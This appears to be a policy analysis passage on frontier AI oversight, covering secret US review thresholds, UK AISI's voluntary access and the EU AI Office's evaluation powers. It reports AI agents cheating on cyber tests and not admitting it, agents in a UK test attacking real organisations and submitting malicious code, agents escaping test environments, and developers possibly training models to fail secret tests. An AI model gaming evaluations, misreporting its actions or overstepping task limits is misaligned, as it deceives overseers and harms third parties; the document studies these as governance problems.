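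The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to these models. The reported text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. A restriction would achieve little by then, but the framework also exempts these models before release, when a test could still matter. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by the four to seven months that UK AISI found on cyber tasks, an ability that brings a closed model under review in January could be publicly available in an unreviewed open-weight model between May and August.

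### The argument over secrecy

Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat. A developer that knew the tasks could avoid the review by training its model to fail them while keeping most of the underlying ability. A good hacking test also consists largely of problems that would be useful to attackers, and a published threshold would show foreign intelligence services roughly what the NSA considers dangerous and how well it can measure that danger.

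Classifying the threshold protects against cheating less than it appears to, because the companies with the most reason to cheat have access to the process. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a benchmark against which industry may assess its own models. Suppose the benchmark scores models from 0 to 100, and a developer can adjust its model's score and learns each time only whether the model is covered. Each answer can halve the range in which the threshold lies, so seven answers are enough to locate it to within a point. The government can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, but then honest developers also learn less.

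The plainest objection to secrecy is that a company cannot tell whether it is covered. Suppose nobody invited Marlow to the White House. Its engineers know that Tern can break into a well-defended simulated network, but they don't know whether that puts Tern above the threshold, and they have never seen the rules that would apply if they asked. They may also need staff with security clearances to work with the benchmark. Semafor reports industry concern that firms in this position will not volunteer. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the rules published.

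Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. The House members asked whether the department had held other models to the standard it applied to Fable 5. If the threshold had been public, any competent laboratory could have looked for the answer. Because it is secret, neither a company that suspects favouritism nor an administration that has been fair can prove its case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

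The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the test questions than for everything else. The NSA could keep its tasks secret, as Scale AI does with DualChem, and still describe the threshold in general terms, for instance as the ability to break into a defended network without human help. That description would give an adversary little information beyond UK AISI's published results. The case for withholding the unclassified framework is weaker still, because rules on confidentiality, storage and deadlines contain no attack techniques.

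### Whether release now depends on approval

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission to launch a model, and the June order disclaims any such requirement. In practice, the leading American developers of closed models probably cannot launch one against the administration's wishes. In June the government twice decided who could use a new model, once under threat of criminal penalties and once by asking. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, its developer cannot realistically refuse. However, both cases predate the framework, and two cases in one month are weak evidence about every launch since.

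The description also applies to only some developers. Developers that publish their models' weights are exempt for now, and Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

Even for the companies it does fit, the arrangement lacks the main benefit of a licence. A carmaker with European approval knows which tests its car has passed and can plan its sales. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval and lost its product within days, over a finding it was not allowed to contest beforehand. The company's statement of 12 June supports a blocking power, provided that it comes through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

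The administration has since told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. On 4 October, as the Washington Examiner reported, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The audit demand is compatible with the June order's clause against licensing, since a company can hire an auditor without asking anyone's permission to release a model. The June order contains no duty to undergo an audit, so it does not make the deadline binding. A developer considering ignoring the deadline has to guess at the consequences, and will probably think of the Fable directive.

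## The United Kingdom: an AI Security Institute without statutory powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is better funded and more open than CAISI, but its legal position is no stronger. No statute gives it the right to see a company's model or the power to act on what it finds.

### A section of a ministry

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is a section of a ministry with no separate legal existence, so ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament. The ministry's name looks out of date, since the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now holds the post in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

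Ministers generally choose the subjects the institute works on and let it choose the experiments. In February 2025 the technology secretary told it to concentrate on security, and in May it published a research agenda with its own priorities. Ministers have since announced additional tasks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a statement of 30 November, commits the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offers the institute's expertise to other countries.

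Parliament has less control over the institute. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute gave evidence on 13 October. The delay broke no rule, and the episode shows that an evaluator inside a ministry risks little by responding slowly to a committee of MPs.

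### Access by consent

Narayan told MPs in evidence on 8 July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already give the institute their recent core frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute has built these relationships one company at a time. The publications listed on UK AISI's website include a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, and an agreement with Microsoft on testing capabilities and safeguards, announced in May 2026. Some developers have also let the institute attack the internal monitors they use to watch their own models, which customers cannot do.

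Developers have several reasons to agree to testing. The institute finds weaknesses in their safeguards before criminals do, and it has government knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that a company can't get by hiring. The institute can't order them to do anything, so a bad result leads to a discussion. Cooperation also weakens the case for a law. The government, in turn, has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, and there is no sign that the credits have affected any test, but a ministry that enforced rules against these two companies would be enforcing them against its own donors.

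Companies give the institute access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In 2024 Computer Weekly covered MPs' concern over reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at Bletchley Park. Similar reports about OpenAI's and Anthropic's next models followed in September 2026, as described above.

The US government can also restrict the institute's access to models. As worded, the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out the institute's British staff along with all other foreigners. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records Byrne saying, while questioning ministers on 8 July, that the United States "has delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". He was referring to Britain generally, not the institute.

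### The record in numbers

The institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a written answer by Narayan in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan added that the findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but gave no example and did not say how many changes were made. CAISI has not made as strong a claim about its 40 evaluations.

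The technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The October Budget package gave the institute an additional £120 million, more than the £100 million its predecessor started with. The Prime Minister's Office speaks of another £500 million, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

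The institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project makes grants for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. By February 2026, it had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects.

### What it publishes and what it keeps back

UK AISI posted about 40 items on its website between January and late October 2026. Most describe methods, software tools, partnerships or general trends. Four have a model's name in the title (Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra), and all four are about hacking in some form.

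That is a small share of what it tests. Before Narayan gave the total of over 30 models, only six had appeared in the titles and summaries on the list, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Others probably appear in the text of longer reports. Google DeepMind also gives early access, but no Google model appears in any title or summary up to late October. Readers looking for a given model's results will often find nothing from the institute itself.

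Some of the work missing from the institute's own list is described in developers' documents. Anthropic, for example, has described the institute's attacks on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which the list omits. When the only account is the developer's, the developer chooses which results to mention and how to describe them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found no problems or the developer left them out.

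Only the institute, the company and the government see the rest, and no statute sets out who decides what to publish. The institute's directors can presumably publish routine research without asking ministers, but the directors are officials, so ministers could overrule them. Ministers can also push for publication. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham had the institute publish *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which he could have kept private. In it, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had briefed him on growing risks.

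### The July 2026 tests

Two reports from the summer of 2026 show how far the institute will go in publishing results that nobody involved can have enjoyed.

On 21 July UK AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat, which meant taking actions outside the scope of the task. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. There were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating is also a problem for the evaluator, because a model that gets round a task can look more capable than it is.

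A week later the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Agents in a cyber test had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counts 122 runs with seven models, and 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. It gives enough detail to work out the split by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
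|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of the runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages should not be read as rates of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The testers had also deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

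The institute found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious case, a human reviewer rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted to a public software project. The institute admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

The institute criticised itself nearly as much as the models. The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring detected it, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert. It then began building live monitoring and tighter network controls, started auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, and arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. Its highest-risk cyber testing stayed paused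 into the autumn.

No law required any of this disclosure. A company in the same position might have disclosed less, as might an evaluator whose minister disliked bad news. There is no evidence linking the disclosure to the September reports, only weeks later, that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold their next models. By November OpenAI was supplying GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

### From a promised bill to a promised compact

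The Labour government that took office in 2024 at first intended to legislate. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill the government was then preparing to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI, but the bill never reached Parliament.

In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, the junior minister who replied, said that regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" and did not mention the institute. Under this approach, the medical regulator handles AI in medicine, the financial regulator handles AI in banking, and so on. This works reasonably well for a tool with one purpose, but does little before the release of a general-purpose model, which has no users yet and therefore no regulator.

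Narayan gave much the same answer in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, but added that the government would act where evidence showed a need. In a Commons exchange on 20 May, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. Narayan replied that a number of those images were already illegal under existing law. The Grok case better supports a power to impose conditions on release than a right of access alone, because a tester with only access could not have stopped the images even if it had foreseen them.

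MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), a summary dated 13 July, describes a proposal of that kind from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when someone identifies a harm. It argues that AISI has built world-class technical capacity but has no connection to regulatory action, so finding a risk does not necessarily lead to preventing it.

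Today Marlow can refuse to show its model Tern to the institute and still launch it in Britain. If Marlow does hand Tern over and the institute finds that Tern can break into a power company's network, Marlow can still launch it. Under the Ada Lovelace proposal, the regulator could demand the model in the first case and insist on stronger safeguards before release in the second.

Pressure grew in September. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Speakers at an event in Parliament called for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human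 Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also called for legislation, and the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI systems, so a bill based on its priorities could leave out any right to test frontier models.

The most direct challenge came on 18 November from Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute and then lists ten gaps around it, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public evaluator and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

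Ministers had meanwhile softened their language without committing themselves. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and promised in an October speech to "legislate wherever necessary".

In his statement of 30 November, Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. At home, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation. He promises to pass a bill on the cyber security of essential services, but the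 statement does not propose a right of access to models.

### Whether compulsion would cost trust and speed

The case against statutory powers is that the institute might gain access to a model by law but lose the developer's help in testing it. The same point about access favours CAISI's agreements.

However, a law that set a minimum would not stop developers from offering more. Events in 2026 also suggest that their cooperation is less fragile than the argument implies, since it survived a report that named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in an embarrassing incident. If OpenAI can tolerate that, it can probably tolerate a power that the government uses only when a company refuses access. But this is only one case, and a blocked launch would hurt a company much more than bad publicity, so these points support a right of access more strongly than a power to block launches. Giving the blocking power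 to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, would help a little, but developers would know that AISI's findings could still reach that regulator.

Statutory powers could also slow testing. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and a formal process with notices and appeals could take longer than that before any test began. But that process need only start when a developer refuses a test, and under the voluntary system a refusal means no test happens. Parliament could require companies to hand over models and leave the choice of tests to the institute.

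Such a law should avoid fixed deadlines, given the institute's pause after July. It would also be difficult to draft. As eWeek notes, it would have to specify whether the test covers only the base model or an agent with tools and network access, and the July incident depended on the tools and network access.

The companies that matter most are American or Chinese, and the business committee concedes that they are outside Britain's jurisdictional reach. A British law could still make access a condition of selling in Britain. Such a rule would be unlikely by itself to drive these companies out, despite fears that it would, because they also sell in the European Union, where the AI Office can compel access. It would do much less about a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories, or one that Washington forbids the company to share.

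## The European Union: the AI Office's power to evaluate models

The European Commission's AI Office can require a developer to hand over a model for testing, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can do. The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the articles on evaluating and withdrawing models.

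The Act allows the AI Office to test models but does not require it to. In its first known uses of the new powers, the Office has sent written questions to developers.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act calls developers "providers" once they put a model on the market. The provider of any general-purpose AI model, roughly one that can do many different kinds of task competently, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Duties are heavier for models "with systemic risk", whose providers must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these risks.

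Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this heavier class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, so the threshold is not decisive. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it can consider factors such as the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

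Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the threshold or the day it learns that the model will. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes this as a duty to give notice when developers know they are building one of the most advanced models. Marlow, the invented company, planned in January to train its model Tern with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, almost ten times the European threshold. It would probably have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that plan, months before there was a model to test.

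### How a case begins

Notification only adds a model's name to the AI Office's list. The Act's main route from notification to an investigation is the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and no country has more than three nationals on the panel.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a point of contact at the developer. A simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60, must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). A third of the members, or 20, can authorise the milder step of asking the Commission to get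 information from a developer.

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission's full powers. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. However, the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for most of that year.

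An alert does not oblige the AI Office to do anything. Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" then use its powers, after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer by a set deadline. This power takes the fewest resources to use and is the one the Commission has used.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

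The European Commission's *Article 92* provides that the AI Office "may conduct evaluations" of a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board. There are two permitted grounds:

- The AI Office wants to know whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers any general-purpose model, but the AI Office has to ask for information first.
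- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This ground covers only models with systemic risk. An alert from the panel is the obvious occasion, but the article's wording ("in particular") leaves the AI Office free to start without one.

Launching a model does not trigger an evaluation. Marlow could notify the Commission about Tern, hear nothing back, and lawfully start selling Tern in Europe without any public body having examined it. Marlow also could not demand a test to show customers a clean result.

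There are practical reasons to let the AI Office choose whether to evaluate a model. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, fewer than half as many people as UK AISI now has on its technical team. A duty to evaluate every model trained with more than 10^25 operations would probably produce many shallow tests. The office is also still working out its methods: the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites outside experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. But this discretion makes it hard to tell whether the office deliberately decided not to test a model or lacked the staff to do so.

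### What the evaluators can demand

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (the connections that software uses to send requests to a model) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording left deeper forms of access open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles most of that dispute. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

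Its second article lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with it. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go further. This amounts to white-box access plus much of what is called outside-the-box access.

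The Commission must fit its request to the purpose of the evaluation. Its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, and may set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer cannot comply by supplying a connection too slow for thousands of runs. Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. That probably covers safeguards that hide what a model can do, so the Commission could require developers to remove them, as OpenAI did voluntarily for the British testers. It is less clear whether a developer must build a version without safeguards if its own staff have never had one, because the regulation covers giving access to models, not making new ones.

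The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If the tests run on Marlow's own servers, Marlow could read every question in its ordinary logs and train Tern to pass the tests. But without those logs, Marlow's security team can't see what is happening on its own servers. UK AISI found in July that a cyber test can go badly wrong when nobody is watching it live, so an evaluator that has the developer's logs turned off needs good monitoring of its own.

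The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, any earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission weighs these factors, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have been simpler but might have left the Commission with few competent people to hire, because private evaluators often get their experience by testing models for the companies that make them.

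Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain adequate security throughout. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission need not act on the objection. The regulation lets it dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This protects the Commission from companies that would object to every expert in turn.

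### Restrictions, interim orders and fines

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to act on its findings by requesting that a developer comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and withdrawal lacks this condition, so only the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate" applies. Read literally, the article would allow the Commission to request a model's withdrawal without having tested it, though EU courts require measures to be proportionate and would probably want strong evidence.

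If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during talks to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the promise or the measures do not work.

A provider can be fined for ignoring a request to take one of these measures, refusing access to a model or giving misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one once turnover passes €500 million. If Marlow takes in €2 billion a year, it risks a fine of up to €60 million. A company that expected to earn far more than that from a model might be tempted to pay, but it would then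 be selling the model in open breach of EU law.

Before it fines a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can ask for an extension. It can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file in full if they agree not to pass them on. The internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel remain closed.

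Article 5 of the implementing regulation provides a faster route. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the developer has broken the Act. Article 5 doesn't require the Commission to give the developer a minimum period to reply before it orders the measures.

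The second condition can prevent the Commission from using an interim order even when a model may be dangerous. Suppose that Marlow has assessed Tern's risks conscientiously and filed all its papers, but reached the wrong conclusion about what Tern can do. Unless that mistake is itself a breach, the Commission has to go through Article 93 instead.

A developer that received such an order might also challenge the Commission's power to issue it. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. An order that keeps a product off the market is arguably more than an arrangement, and the Commission cannot give itself new powers through an implementing regulation. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions and that the interim order only imposes them earlier. But Article 93 refers to requests rather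 than orders, so the objection has some force.

### From an alert to a restriction

Suppose Marlow launches Tern in Europe without publishing its weights, and members of the scientific panel then suspect that Tern can break into power companies' networks. The timing below is invented, except where the third column gives a minimum.

| Day | What happens | Time limit in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 of the 60 panel members vote for an alert, and the AI Office informs the AI Board | None |
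| 3 | The Commission asks Marlow for its own test results (Article 91) | The Commission sets it: two weeks |
| 24 | After consulting the AI Board, the Commission requests access to Tern's weights and hosting systems (Article 92) | The Commission sets it: one week |
| 31 | Outside experts begin three weeks of tests, in which Tern breaks into a simulated power company | None |
| 53 | The Commission tells Marlow that it plans to restrict Tern | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
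| 68 | The Commission requests that Marlow stop offering Tern in the EU until it has a working filter (Article 93) | The Commission sets it: one week |

The 10 working days come from the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers products in general. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) that extends the regulation's procedural rights to providers of general-purpose models.

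Tern leaves the European market after 75 days. The Commission controls most of that time. It could skip the request for test results, because the second ground for an evaluation does not require one, and it could shorten the hearing by citing urgency. It could not shorten the tests much without weakening the evidence. If Marlow had published Tern's weights at launch, anyone could have downloaded them during those 75 days.

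If Marlow refuses to comply, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine and send preliminary findings. Marlow's time to answer starts on the next working day, so if the findings arrive on a Monday, it has at least until the end of the Monday three weeks later. The restriction applies only in the EU, so Marlow could keep selling Tern to Americans throughout.

### What the public would learn

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation or to announce that one has taken place. The AI Office must inform the AI Board about the measures it takes, so the member states' representatives would know about the evaluation. Under Article 52 the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which would show that Tern belongs to the class but not how it performed.

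The Commission may publish more, but it must keep business secrets and other confidential information out of anything it discloses from formal proceedings. It can require a company to give reasons for each document it claims is confidential, and can overrule the claim if the information isn't secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

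These rules mainly protect information that companies hand over. A bare finding by the Commission's own testers, such as that Tern broke into the simulated network in eight runs out of ten, is probably not Marlow's business secret, and the Commission could publish it with the dangerous details removed. Publication is a policy choice, as it is at UK AISI, and it is not yet clear how open the Commission will be.

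### Models that are still in the laboratory

In August, two months before the launch, Marlow's engineers were using Tern for their own research. Whether the AI Office could have examined it then depends largely on how the Act defines a general-purpose AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* quotes the definition, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release on the market. Article 2 of the Act separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

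The developers' reading is the more natural one. Article 92 allows evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and the definition of such models excludes those still in the laboratory. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that keeps a model to itself is not that model's provider. There is also a policy argument for this reading, since a company that can be fined for an accident during testing has a reason to test less or to say less about what happened. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents in 2026.

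The Commission's side can draw on other parts of the Act. The duty to notify can begin before training does, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. A third argument, weaker in law than it sounds, is that when an agent leaves its test environment and attacks a real company, its actions are hard to describe as laboratory work. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an unintended escape does not fit this definition well.

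Both exclusions concern the time before release, so neither clearly protects tests on a model that is already on the market. Developers constantly test new versions of old models, however, so it matters when a new version counts as a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, treat everything that a developer builds on one large initial training run as the same model. On that view, the AI Act would cover a test version if it shared its initial training with a product already on the market.

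The Commission is probably entitled to question a company about an escape by an unreleased model. A company with frontier models on sale must have sound procedures for managing their risks, and the escape is evidence about those procedures. Fining the company for the escape itself would be much harder to defend if the model had never been on the market. The AI Office has very little legal basis to act on a model that a company uses internally and never releases.

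### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face, according to an earlier Euractiv report. The notification does not concede that the Act applies, but it makes it a little more awkward for OpenAI to argue later that it does not.

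On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The same day, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the two companies. It also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

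The Commission has since confirmed the requests. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. The panel contributed some of the questions. This is a smaller role than the Act's alert procedure gives it, but it involved the experts quickly and without a vote of 31 members.

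Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month, but they had not begun as of 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, and notes that the decision could be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would draw the Commission into the dispute over the exclusion.

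The Commission would not need to open proceedings to test a model, since the implementing regulation allows it to use its investigative powers beforehand. It is also under little time pressure, because it has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

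## China and South Korea: testing and safety duties set by regulation

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to test it, send the results to the internet regulator and wait for a filing number. The US, Britain and the EU have no general requirement for an official check of this kind before launch. South Korea regulates far fewer models. Since January 2026 its AI Basic Act has placed safety duties on companies whose models took a very large amount of compute to train, but it leaves the testing to them.

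### Which Chinese services need a filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on generative AI with six other agencies in July 2023. In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

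*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice that wording covers every AI service open to the public, including image generators and programming interfaces, not just news apps and social networks. Foreign services need a filing too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple Intelligence had completed its filing for Apple's tablets and laptops.

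Offering a service to the public triggers the duties. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in mainland China. If Marlow, the invented company, were Chinese, it could train its model Tern and let its engineers use it from August without contacting the CAC. It would need a filing only to open Tern to the Chinese public in October, regardless of Tern's training compute or hacking ability.

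Apps that simply call a model with an existing filing follow a lighter procedure. They register with a local CAC office, while the underlying service goes through the full national process.

The filing duty is less clear when a developer only publishes a model's weights. The Measures regulate services, and a file for download is arguably not a service, although anyone who built a public chatbot on the weights would need a filing. It is also unclear whether a new version of a model needs its own filing. DeepSeek had only two entries in the CAC's algorithm register by November 2025, the first from June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. DeepSeek may have released that model under an existing entry.

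### Question banks and pass marks

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out the details of the assessment. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the standard by a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

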